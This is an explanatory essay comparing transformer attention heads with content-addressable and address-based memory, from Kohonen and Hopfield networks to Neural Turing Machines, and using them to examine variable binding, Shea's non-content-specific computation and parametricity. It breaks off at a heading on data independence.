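# Retrieval by content and content-independent operation in attention circuits

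## What are attention heads, memory addresses and variables?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another, and it usually finds the right place by comparing a cue with something stored at every earlier place. A memory address, in a computer, is a number that identifies a storage location regardless of what the location holds. A variable, in a program or a formula, is a name that can stand for different things at different times. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades over whether thinking requires variables. In 2021, researchers began to describe how small transformers work head by head, which added a new kind of evidence to that debate.

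### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which can be one token when a space precedes it but two, "R" and "alph", when it opens a paragraph. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers, and large models can use tens of thousands. One can picture a vector as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results. For arrows of a given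 length, it is largest when they point the same way.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer contains an attention block, in which several heads run in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions.

Each block computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Every position therefore has a running vector that starts as the token's own and accumulates contributions from each layer. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer communicates through it. A head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream (limited sets of directions within the full space), often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can therefore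 write at the same position without disturbing each other, and what a head writes stays there until a later component cancels it. As a result, the stream at one position may hold information about quite different tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The attention formula

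Each head has matrices of numbers, fixed by training, that turn the stream at every position into three shorter vectors. The query vector represents what the head seeks from that position. The key vector is what the head matches the position on, and the value vector is what the position hands over if the head attends to it. In symbols, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack up the query, key and value vectors of all positions, one row each, and d is how many numbers a key contains (64 in the original transformer). The product QKᵀ is a table of dot products, every query with every key.

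For example, suppose d is 4 and the query at the current position has dot products of 6, 2 and 0 with the keys at three earlier positions. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 3, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total, giving weights of roughly 84, 11 and 4 percent. The head then blends the three value vectors in those proportions, so every position contributes according to how well its key matches the query. If the first dot product were 20 instead of 6, the first position would get over 99.9 percent of the weight, and the result would be almost the same as fetching that position's value alone.

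Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because longer vectors would otherwise produce more extreme scores. If the numbers in queries and keys behave like independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Extreme scores saturate the softmax, which leaves almost no training signal for adjusting the model's parameters. Language models also apply a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions then get an attention weight of zero, so a head draws only on the current position and earlier ones.

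One more matrix, the output matrix, turns the blend back into a vector of full length, which the head adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the whole computation falls into two parts. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, M for the combined query and key matrices, and C for the combined value and output matrices. Then

score of position j from position i = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d

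output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ C xⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that the softmax assigns to position j. M appears only in the scores and C only in the output. The query-key part, M, determines where the head attends; the value-output part, C, determines what it passes on from there. One could record all the attention weights in one run of a model, hold them fixed in a second run, and study what the heads pass on as a separate matter. In a model built from attention alone, with the weights frozen like this, the final scores are simply a linear function of the input tokens.

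The division causes observable errors. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models in which a single head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", and what it passes on from "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because this contribution is the same whichever word the head attends from, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers saw errors of this type frequently. The division also matters for content-independence, because one part of a head could depend heavily on which tokens are present while the other treats them all alike.

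### How position enters

Nothing in the formula refers to word order. If the earlier tokens were shuffled, a head in the first layer would return the same blend, because the keys and their attached value vectors would be the same. Designers therefore have to supply position separately. Vaswani and colleagues did this by adding a vector to each token's vector, built from sines and cosines and different at each position. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that with this scheme the score expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Training can strengthen or weaken each term, so a head may match on a token's identity, its position, or a mixture of the two.

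Most current models instead use rotary encoding, which Su and colleagues proposed. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the unrotated vectors and the distance between the two positions. The rotation happens inside the attention head. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that it adds no position vector to the residual stream.

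### Cells, addresses and variables

The memory of an ordinary computer consists of cells, each holding a pattern of bits. The computer writes to memory by setting the pattern in a cell, and reads from it by retrieving the pattern for use in a later step. Both operations need an address. The psychologist Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Representation*, observes that writing information to memory would be pointless without some means of finding it again.

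Take a program of three statements:

x = 5; y = 3; print x

Suppose the computer has reserved cell 14 for x and cell 15 for y. It runs the first statement by writing 5 into cell 14, and the second by writing 3 into cell 15. For the third, it goes from the name x to address 14, reads the cell and prints 5. Here x is a variable, and 5 is its bound value, which is what x currently stands for. (A bound value is unrelated to an attention head's value vector, although both are called "value".) Going from a variable to its bound value is called dereferencing. If the program had begun with x = 8, the computer would have read the same cell and printed 8. It doesn't compare the 5 with anything to find it.

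Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) write in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* that this arrangement separates a computation from the values it works on, so one procedure serves for any input. Gallistel's favourite illustration is the western scrub jay, which hides food in as many as 30,000 places and finds it again months later. If a jay can set a course from any cache to any other, there are about 900 million possible journeys, and it is hard to believe that the brain has a separate circuit for each. A single circuit that subtracts one remembered position from another would work for all of them if it could take any two stored positions as input.

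The value bound to a variable may itself be an address. In Gallistel's account of indirect addressing, the symbol for a variable such as "distance to the food" leads to a cell that contains a second address, and the cell at that address contains the distance, say 10 metres. When the distance changes, the computer overwrites only the last cell. Reaching a bound value through a separate item that holds its location is called indirection. The chain can be longer, as in the programs Wu and colleagues use, which have lines such as w = j, j = k and k = 2. Finding the value of w then requires going from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2.

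A transformer has no such numbered cells, but Wu and colleagues describe its residual stream as an addressable memory, as do the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The comparison is partly apt, since heads write into particular subspaces and later heads read from them. But the function of an address is split between two mechanisms. A head's matrices, fixed by training, determine which directions of the stream it reads, while the match between query and keys, computed anew for each text, determines the position it reads from.

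### The dispute, and a test case

Classicists hold that thought needs operations over variables, like those in a computer program, while connectionists hold that networks of simple units, joined by associations of varying strength, are enough. The classicists' best-known argument comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who pointed out in 1988 that whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that a system of symbols explains this easily, because both thoughts have the same parts in the same kind of structure, whereas one can wire a network to have either capacity without the other. Paul Smolensky answered with networks that bind roles to their fillers mathematically, though he granted that it takes ingenuity to make a network do what symbol systems do almost automatically. Kenneth Aizawa objected that a classical machine with symbols for John,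 Mary and loves does not guarantee that whoever can think one of these thoughts can think the other either, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Some researchers doubt how far people process symbols at all, a view that Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013) report in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, although their example, "I want to desk you", shows how readily a reader puts an unlikely word into the role of verb. If a network did handle variables, some classicists would reply that it had merely implemented a classical architecture. The matter remains open. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) criticises the 1988 conclusion but holds that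 its challenge has not been met.

The induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in successive layers that predicts B after reading A B … A. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". The first head, called the previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before. The second, called the induction head, finds the position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

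This circuit has become a test case for several reasons. It is small enough for Elhage and colleagues to have traced how it works in a transformer with two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also found heads with the same behaviour in language models of every size they studied, provided the model had more than one layer. They identify such heads by running a model on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats, so that statistics about which words tend to follow which are no help, and they stress that the rule holds regardless of what A and B are. Millière and Buckner count the circuit as an instance of what the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls non-content-specific computation. They say that the place where it stores the preceding token works "rather like a variable", and they find the retrieval "somewhat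 analogous" to indirect addressing.

Yet the induction head finds B by comparing the current token with earlier tokens, and `print x` involved no such comparison. Some classicists treat that difference as decisive. *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition* (Nagle, Stevensen and Ball, 2021) summarizes Gallistel and Adam King as arguing that cognition rests on a memory that stores each item under an address and is not content-addressable, meaning that it does not find items by what they contain. So the same circuit can look independent of content or thoroughly dependent on it, according to which step one examines and what one means by "content". Which kind of content-independence do variables need, and which kind does the induction circuit have?

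## How does retrieval by content differ from retrieval by location?

A computer with random access can jump to a memory cell in one step if it has the cell's address. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, compare this with a Turing machine, the idealised computer of complexity theory, which has to move along a tape to reach the item it needs. Sorting n items with random access takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, but simulating the same procedure on a Turing machine can take up to n² log n, since each access may require moving far along the tape.

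Retrieval by content starts from a description of the item. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, John Hopfield (1982) gives the example of a memory that holds a reference to a 1941 article by Kramers and Wannier in the *Physical Review*. The input "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier". A computer that reads by address can do the same only if a program searches the cells or keeps an index of what each one contains. A description with one wrong letter usually still leads to the right item, whereas an address with one wrong digit leads to an unrelated one.

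### Kohonen's matrix

Researchers have built memories of the second kind from simple networks since at least the 1970s. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stores pairs of vectors. Each pair consists of a key k and a value v that the key should bring back. For every pair, the memory multiplies each number in the value by each number in the key, which gives a table called an outer product, and it adds all the tables together into one matrix:

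M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

To read, one multiplies the matrix by a query q:

Mq = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + …

A query returns every stored value in proportion to how well its key matches the query. If the keys have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, querying with one of them returns its value exactly. Otherwise the result also contains some of the other values, an effect Kohonen calls crosstalk.

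Two keys of length 1, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a dot product of 0.6. If their values are the single numbers 5 and 3, the matrix is 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6.8, 2.4). Both pairs are spread over the same two entries, so neither value can be read from a single location. Querying with the first key gives 6.8, which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second.

The query (1, −0.75) works better. Its dot product is 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so it returns exactly 5. The best cue for an item can therefore differ from the item's key and depend on what else is in the memory. Transformers learn separate matrices for queries and keys, so an attention head can find an item by matching a query to a key that the query doesn't resemble.

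Kohonen also showed that part of a key can be enough to retrieve a pattern, and that the memory works with many of its entries missing. In one simulation, the patterns were pictures on a grid of 140 points, and each picture served as its own key. Kohonen used 4,000 memory elements instead of the 19,600 entries in a complete matrix. Each element was connected to two randomly chosen points, and both pictures were stored in the same elements. A cue that resembled one of the pictures retrieved that picture, with some gaps.

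### Hopfield's network

Hopfield objected that linear memories of this type cannot select one output when a cue mixes several stimuli. A cue made of 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another produces 0.6 of one output plus 0.4 of the other, which is generally meaningless. In Hopfield's own network, the units are either on or off, and the connection strengths come from a sum of outer products like Kohonen's, with every pattern as its own key. Unlike a linear memory, the network keeps updating after the cue arrives. At random moments, each unit adds up the signals from the others and switches on if the total is above a threshold, or off if it is below. When the connections are symmetric, these switches lower a quantity that Hopfield likens to energy, until the network reaches a state in which no unit changes. Ideally, that state is one of the stored patterns.

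A network of four units can show the repair. Each unit is +1 when on and −1 when off, and the network stores the single pattern (+1, −1, +1, +1). The connection between any two units is the product of their stored states. If the network starts with the third unit wrong, at (+1, −1, −1, +1), that unit receives (+1)(+1) from the first, (−1)(−1) from the second and (+1)(+1) from the fourth. The total is +3, so the third unit switches to +1. The total signal to each of the other units favours its current state, so the network has recovered the pattern.

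The repairs become less reliable when the network stores many patterns. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, Hopfield changed some units in a pattern and let the network run. The network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90 percent of the time when up to five units were wrong, but only about 20 percent of the time when twelve were. It can hold roughly 0.15 patterns per unit before errors become severe. With 100 units and 15 patterns, about half of the patterns survived with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states.

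Classical Hopfield networks store few patterns because their capacity grows only in proportion to the number of units (*Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories*, 2025). They in effect square the match between the current state and each stored pattern. Later researchers increased capacity by giving good matches disproportionately more weight than mediocre ones. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with higher powers, and others then used an exponential.

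### From Hopfield networks to attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version from on-off units to vectors of ordinary numbers. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and q is the current state, one step of their network is

new q = X softmax(β Xᵀq)

Here Xᵀq contains the match between q and each stored pattern. The sharpness β multiplies these matches before the softmax turns them into weights for blending the patterns. The attention formula has the same form, with 1/√d in place of β.

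The query (1, 0) has matches of 1 and 0.6 with the two keys from before, and a sharpness of 10 scales these to scores of 10 and 6. The softmax turns the scores into weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the network returns (0.993, 0.014), almost exactly the first pattern. Blending the values 5 and 3 with the same weights gives 4.96, whereas Kohonen's memory gave 6.8.

Accuracy depends on how much a pattern differs from the others. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as its match with itself minus its best match with any other pattern. In the example this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Multiplying by the sharpness gives 4, so the second weight is smaller than the first by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The researchers prove that the error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, that one step is typically enough for well-separated patterns, and that the number of random patterns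 the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. When patterns are close together, the network returns an average of them. If the second key were (0.995, 0.1), the weights would be about 51 and 49 percent, and the network would return about 4 rather than either stored value, 5 or 3.

Ramsauer and colleagues describe their update as equivalent to transformer attention. This is exactly true for a head whose projection matrices change nothing, so that the head matches on the stored vectors and returns those same vectors. To get closer to a real head, they add matrices for queries and keys and then multiply the retrieved blend by another matrix, so they compute the values from the keys. A transformer instead computes keys and values separately from the residual stream, so its values can contain information that its keys lack.

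### What the cue matches and what comes back

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, treat all these memories as one scheme with two adjustable parts, a measure of how similar a query is to each key and a function that separates similar memories. Kohonen's matrix uses the dot product and leaves the similarity scores unchanged, while attention puts them through a softmax. Retrieving only the best match would be ideal if there were no noise, but when there is noise, even a small disturbance can bring back entirely the wrong item.

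A Hopfield network is the special case in which keys and values are the same, so it can only return a completed version of what the cue matched. When keys and values differ, the key can be whatever makes an item easy to find, and the value can be whatever is useful once the item is found. Gershman and colleagues compare this to a book, whose index helps a reader find a subject but doesn't contain what the text says about it. In a small simulation, they trained pairs of two-dimensional keys and values to return one of two fixed vectors, (0, 1) or (1, 0), depending on each pair's class. The keys of the two classes moved into opposite quadrants, where a dot product separates them easily, while the values moved towards the two target vectors.

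Gershman and colleagues propose that human memory also works this way, with keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex. Some of the evidence is that people sometimes seem to match a key without retrieving its value. People with a word on the tip of their tongue know that they have it, and people can tell whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. This support is indirect, and Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether keys are unavailable for recall, because a value may store some of the same information.

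Separating keys from values makes the word "content" ambiguous. Gershman and colleagues call Hopfield networks content-addressable because a query matches the values directly, but they also apply the term to a memory that stores its values separately from its keys. An attention head qualifies under the second usage but generally not under the first. The second, broader usage fits the term "content-addressable lookup", which covers any retrieval that compares a cue with something stored, whether or not the cue is related to the item retrieved.

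If we replace the value 5 with 8 in the two-key example and keep the keys the same, the query (1, 0) still gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02, but the result becomes 7.91. The lookup depends on the content of the keys, not the values. Changing what is retrieved without changing the lookup would be impossible in a Hopfield network, because changing a stored pattern also changes which cues lead to it.

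In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) takes the division further by interpreting keys as roles, such as subject or premise, and value vectors as the fillers of those roles. A query then specifies a role, and attention returns its filler. The analogy holds best when keys are nearly at right angles to each other and attention is concentrated on few positions, since otherwise the fillers mix, as in Kohonen's memory. However, the attention formula doesn't require keys to represent roles. A key is whatever the trained matrix extracts from the residual stream.

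### The Neural Turing Machine

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, built a network that could retrieve by both content and location. It has a controller, itself a neural network, and a memory matrix in which each row is a location. To read, the controller gives every row a weight and receives the weighted average of the rows.

The controller can choose the weights on memory rows in two ways. In content-based addressing, it produces a vector, compares it with every row and turns the similarities into weights with a softmax. In location-based addressing, it shifts an existing set of weights along the memory, for example by one row forwards, regardless of what the rows contain. The two can be combined, so that the controller finds a row by content and then moves to the next one. The rows have no address numbers, and "location" means a position relative to where the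 weights were before the shift.

Graves and colleagues wanted location-based addressing because in some tasks a variable may contain anything but still needs "a recognisable name or address". A procedure that multiplies x by y must work for any two numbers, so the controller should store them at two locations and fetch them from there. Content-based addressing seems unworkable for this purpose because, in this machine, the cue is compared with the same row that will be returned. If the row for x holds only the number 5, the controller needs a cue that resembles 5 to find it, so it would need the value of x before looking it up.

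Graves and colleagues observe that content-based addressing is nonetheless "strictly more general", because a row could include information about its own location. If the row for x held a label as well as the 5, a cue that resembled the label would find it. In practice, however, they found that built-in shifts were essential for some kinds of generalisation. They trained the machine to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors, and it could then copy sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 it still reproduced most of the sequence, but it duplicated one vector and pushed all the later ones back by a step. It had learned to jump to the start of the sequence by content and then advance one row at a time. They note that this stepping would not have carried over to long sequences without shifts relative to the previous location.

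Another task combined the methods in a way that resembles induction. The machine received a list of items, then one of them again, and had to output the item that followed it in the list. It learned to write a compressed summary of each item into memory, recompute the summary when the item reappeared, find the matching row by content, and shift by one row. Graves and colleagues regard this as a simple case of indirection, in which one item points to another.

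### Location stored as content

Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) made the labelled row an explicit design in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*. They divide each memory cell into an address vector and a content vector. Training sets the address vectors, which stay fixed in use. The content vectors start at zero in every episode, and the controller can rewrite them. They call this location-based addressing, although the machine still finds cells by comparing a cue with each cell.

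The cue covers both halves of the cell, so the controller can search by address, by content or by both. But even when the cue specifies only an address, a cell's content affects the match, because the machine uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. If all addresses have length 1 and the cue is exactly the address of one cell, the similarity is 1 when that cell is empty. If the cell's content also has length 1, the whole cell has length √2 and the similarity falls to about 0.71, so an empty cell whose address has a similarity of 0.8 with the cue would score higher. With a plain dot product, the content would not affect the match, because it would be multiplied by the zeros in the cue's content half.

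Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate a random-access memory. In their construction, the model records every change to memory in its text as an address followed by a value, both in binary. To read an address, it attends to the most recent entry with matching address bits, and a second attention step retrieves the value at a fixed distance from there. With bits written as +1 and −1, two addresses of w bits have a dot product of w when they are identical and at most w − 2 when they are not, so a matching address always scores higher than a non-matching one. When the program assigns a new value to the same address, the model adds another entry and keeps the old one. Attention then has to favor the later entry, which is unnecessary in a computer that overwrites its memory cells.

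The proof settles the claim of generality in principle, but it concerns weights that the researchers choose and heads that attend only to the best match. In another version, the model has a fixed width, and each number v becomes a vector that points in the direction (v, 1, −v, −1). Equal numbers still match best, but the vectors for 99 and 100 are so nearly parallel that their dot product is only about five billionths below 1. A softmax would need a sharpness of nearly 800 million to favour one over the other as clearly as in the two-key example. A computer simply treats cells 99 and 100 as different cells, whereas how well a matching system can distinguish them depends on how it represents addresses.

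A model also has to learn to use information about position. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, trained small pretrained language models to read a complete string of 0s and 1s and then write, for each bit, whether the number of 1s up to that bit was odd or even. The model has to return to the third bit for the third answer, and so on, which requires retrieval by position. After training on strings of 10 to 20 bits, the models failed on longer ones, and their attention became scrambled just after the twentieth answer. The researchers then put a random word before each bit and repeated that word before the corresponding answer. This let the model find the right bit by matching words, and it made no errors on strings of up to 60 bits.

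Only some kinds of tags worked. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the models again failed beyond the trained lengths, where tags such as 21 were new. Random words that differed between the string and the answers did not help either, so tags do not work merely by making each bit distinctive. Even the successful tags failed in a model that had not first been trained on ordinary text. Location can therefore be stored as content, but a model that has learned to use some locations may still be unable to use new ones.

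In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, Faria and Candido Junior (2026) removed content-based addressing from the Neural Turing Machine and kept only the shifts. They trained this version on six tasks, including reversing a string and adding binary numbers, with inputs of up to 40 symbols. On inputs of 41 to 120 symbols, the best runs of both this version and the original design were perfect on every task, while no transformer got above 65 percent. However, only 55 percent of the new version's runs reached perfect accuracy. None of the six tasks requires finding an item from a description, so they favour a memory that moves step by step. Still, content-based addressing can represent more and still be less helpful for learning a procedure that works at any length.

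If a system can use matching to find a location, the fact that it makes a comparison doesn't by itself show that the lookup depends on the bound value. The lookup depends on the value only if changing the value changes what the cue is compared with. In a computer, replacing 5 with 8 in cell 14 never affects how the program finds the cell. The same is true of Li and colleagues' simulated memory, even though every read there uses a match. In a Hopfield network, changing the stored value does affect the lookup, as it does in a Neural Turing Machine that looks for an unlabelled row by its content.

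An attention head can retrieve by content or by location, because its key and value vectors come from the same residual stream. Suppose the stream at some position has four numbers, two for a label and two for a bound value. If the key matrix reads only the label, changing the bound value doesn't affect how much the head attends to that position. If the key matrix also reads the bound value, the same change can shift the head's attention to another position. The two heads use the same formula and differ only in their trained matrices.

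## When is an operation blind to content?

An attention head performs the same arithmetic on every text, but the position it attends to may depend entirely on which tokens are present. The operation could be called content-independent because the procedure never changes, or content-dependent because the result does. Philosophers, computer scientists and logicians have all tried to define content-neutral operations, but their definitions differ on whether such an operation may check if two items are the same.

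### Shea's distinction

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, starts with an ordinary network that has learned to label images. The network labels images in one region of its input space "train" and images in another region "cherry". How it should respond to trains doesn't indicate how it should respond to cherries. This is partly why such networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. An adjustment that helps with one set of images can undo what the network learned about another.

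Logical inference, by contrast, proceeds in the same way whatever its premises are about. From "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", it follows that Abe flies, and the inference is the same if we replace sparrows with robins. Anyone who can make it can also conclude that Oleg is skittish from "all meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat". Shea contrasts this with a thinker who goes directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" without representing the premise that dogs bark. That step usually leads from a true premise to a true conclusion, but only because most dogs bark, so it doesn't help the thinker decide whether parrots fly.

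A step is faithful to content if its outputs are true, or at least likely to be true, when its inputs are. It is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the specific contents represented at its input and output. Examples are the step from dogs to barking and the step from an image to the label "train". In non-content-specific computation, the reason a procedure is the right one to use doesn't depend on the particular contents.

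Two people can both conclude that Fido barks by these different means. One has a habit of expecting dogs to bark. The other recalls that all dogs bark and applies this to Fido, just as one applies the premise about sparrows to Abe. We can't tell from the conclusion alone how either person reached it. Shea suggests that this difference in means is also a good way to distinguish rules from associations. The rule that one may infer x from "x and y" works in the same way whichever statements replace x and y, whereas an association is a disposition to move from specific inputs to specific outputs.

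### Comparing a new case with everything in memory

Shea's main example from AI is a system that learns to play video games and stores the screens it has encountered and the rewards that followed. When a new screen appears, the system calculates how similar it is to each stored screen. It then estimates the value of an action by averaging what that action earned before, giving more weight to more similar screens. Suppose moving left earned 10 points on one stored screen and none on another, and their similarities to the new screen give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The estimate for moving left is then 9 points.

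This is content-addressable lookup. It closely resembles attention, with the new screen as the query, the stored screens as keys and the rewards as values. The estimate depends on what the screens show, but Shea counts the computation as non-content-specific because the system calculates similarity in the same way for every pair of new and stored screens, and the correctness of this procedure does not depend on facts about any particular screen. Under this definition, an operation can compare contents, and even measure how similar they are, without being content-specific.

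However, whether a step is non-content-specific depends on where it begins. Shea mentions that some of these systems use a neural network to turn screens into vectors, which it gradually improves on the basis of reward. Measuring the distance between two vectors is the same calculation for every pair, but the network had to learn from experience which screens should have similar vectors. The step is non-content-specific if it starts from the vectors, but if it starts from the screens, it includes a mapping that works only because of what the screens contain. The same ambiguity affects an attention head, because training also sets its query and key matrices. The head that Elhage and colleagues found attending from "in" back to "keep" multiplies the two tokens' vectors by a fixed matrix, as it would for any other tokens, but one could equally describe it as having learned an association between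 two English words.

### Broader than variables

Shea considers non-content-specific computation a more general category than variable binding. The inference about Abe is non-content-specific, and so is the algebraic inference from (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1 to 2x = x² + 1 − (x − 1)². The algebra uses a variable, which is a representation whose content is yet to be specified, while the inference about Abe uses only representations of sparrows, flying and one particular bird. Shea sees variables as an especially flexible way to compute like this, but the game-playing system does it with particular remembered screens.

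Shea makes a similar claim about role-filler independence, the ability to reason about a relation no matter which items stand in it. A family tree of the Romanovs may consist of portraits of particular people, but a line can connect a parent to a child whoever they are, so the tree has roles with interchangeable fillers but no variables. A remembered screen can have even less structure, since it may be just a list of numbers with no parts the system could recombine. The distinction is less sharp here than with variables, though, because Shea also writes that non-content-specific computation over particular representations requires "something like role-filler independence".

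Millière and Buckner classify the induction circuit as non-content-specific, but that category is broad enough to include circuits without variables. Their classification therefore doesn't establish that the circuit performs what the psychologist Gary Marcus calls operations over variables.

### Does the definition give clear verdicts on trained networks?

Shea warns that whether an operation is blind to content depends on the level of description. Every unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function, regardless of what the activity represents. At a lower level, the physics of the chips is the same for all contents, and the computer that runs the network uses variables throughout. If uniformity at any level were enough, every network would be non-content-specific. Shea's claims concern patterns of activity across whole layers, because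 the network's task is to transform one such pattern into another. The fact that all attention heads use the same formula therefore doesn't settle whether a particular head's computation is content-specific.

Shea treats this as an empirical question at the level of these patterns. He cites an analysis by Güçlü and van Gerven suggesting that a network trained to classify images turns edges and blobs into contours and textures, and these into parts of objects. If so, different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes, much as dogs lead to barking. Such networks apply the same weights to every region of an image, but they can still treat different patterns differently. For transformers, Shea cites evidence that some components perform "relatively non-content-specific operations", such as attending to words in the object role or tracking which expressions refer to the same thing.

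The definition hardly allows an operation to be "relatively" blind to content, since a step either is or isn't faithful only because of its specific contents. A head that attends to objects may work for every kind of noun, but it has to detect them by some feature, which may be specific to English.

Learned copying is also hard to classify. A network could copy tokens using a table of 50,000 entries, one per token, in which "cat" leads to "cat" and "tax" leads to "tax". Every entry is right for the same reason, which suggests that the copying is non-content-specific. But the network has no single procedure for all tokens, and the table would have no entry for a new one. Shea describes non-content-specific computation both as a step that is right for general reasons and as a single procedure for all inputs, and the table fits only the first description.

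### Replacing and renaming

A more formal approach is to change the contents and check whether the output changes to match. Let h be a rule that assigns to every item the item that should take its place, and let h(s) be the sequence s with all its items replaced. An operation f commutes with h if it makes no difference whether one replaces the items before the operation or after it:

f(h(s)) = h(f(s)), for every sequence s

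Given the pair (A, C), one operation could copy the first item and another could test whether the two items are the same.

| Replacement | Pair | Copy the first item | Compare the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (A, C) | A | different |
| A becomes X, C becomes Y | (X, Y) | X | different |
| A and C both become X | (X, X) | X | same |

Copying returns whatever replaced A, so it commutes with both replacements and with any other. Comparison returns "same" or "different", which isn't one of the items being replaced, so it commutes with a replacement only if its answer stays the same. The answer stays "different" when A and C become X and Y, but changes to "same" when A and C are merged. Comparison commutes only with one-to-one replacement, or renaming, which keeps different items different.

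An operation passes the replacement test if it commutes with every replacement, including those that merge items. It passes the renaming test if it commutes with every one-to-one replacement. Some operations fail both. For example, an operation that outputs B if the first item is A, and otherwise copies the first item, gives B for (A, C). Swapping the names A and C changes the pair to (C, A), and the output becomes C, but the same swap applied to the original output leaves it as B.

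Both tests depend only on inputs and outputs, so the copying table with 50,000 entries would pass them as long as every replacement came from its vocabulary.

### Theorems for free

Computer scientists know the replacement test as a property of polymorphic functions, which work on data of more than one type. A function that reverses lists, for instance, can reverse a list of letters or a list of numbers. *Parametricity*, a chapter of Cambridge lecture notes, distinguishes parametric polymorphism, where a function behaves uniformly for all types, from ad hoc polymorphism, where its behaviour can vary with the type.

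*Theorems for free!* (Wadler, 1989) shows how to derive a theorem about a parametric function from its type alone. If a function takes a list of items of any type and returns a list of items of the same type, it commutes with every replacement of the items. The function has no operations for items of an unknown type, so it can only rearrange them. Reversing the list a, b, c and then replacing each letter with its numerical code gives 99, 98, 97. Replacing the letters first gives 97, 98, 99, which reverses to the same list.

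A function that removes odd numbers doesn't commute in this way. It reduces the list 1, 2, 3 to 2, and adding one then gives 3. If we add one first, the list becomes 2, 3, 4, and the function leaves 2, 4. Wadler explains that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the function works only on integers and so has a more specific type.

The programming language Miranda has an equality test that can compare two items of any type. If the test were parametric, Wadler's method would imply that x = y and h(x) = h(y) always have the same answer, whatever the replacement h. But the answers differ when h maps two different items x and y to the same one. Wadler concludes that programmers cannot define such a test within the pure polymorphic lambda calculus, the minimal programming language to which the method applies. They can add equality as a built-in operation, but then the theorems no longer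 hold for everything written with it.

Standard ML and Haskell solve the problem by recording in a function's type that its items must have an equality test. The theorem for such a function covers only one-to-one replacements. For example, a function that removes adjacent duplicates turns 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 1. If we rename 2 as 7 in the input, the function returns 1, 7, 1, which is also what we get by renaming 2 in the original output. If we instead replace 2 with 1, the input becomes six 1s and the function returns a single 1, but making that replacement in the original output gives three 1s. Sorting also uses the order of the items, and Wadler shows that it commutes with replacements that preserve this order. An operation commutes with fewer replacements when it uses more information about its items.

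### Data independence

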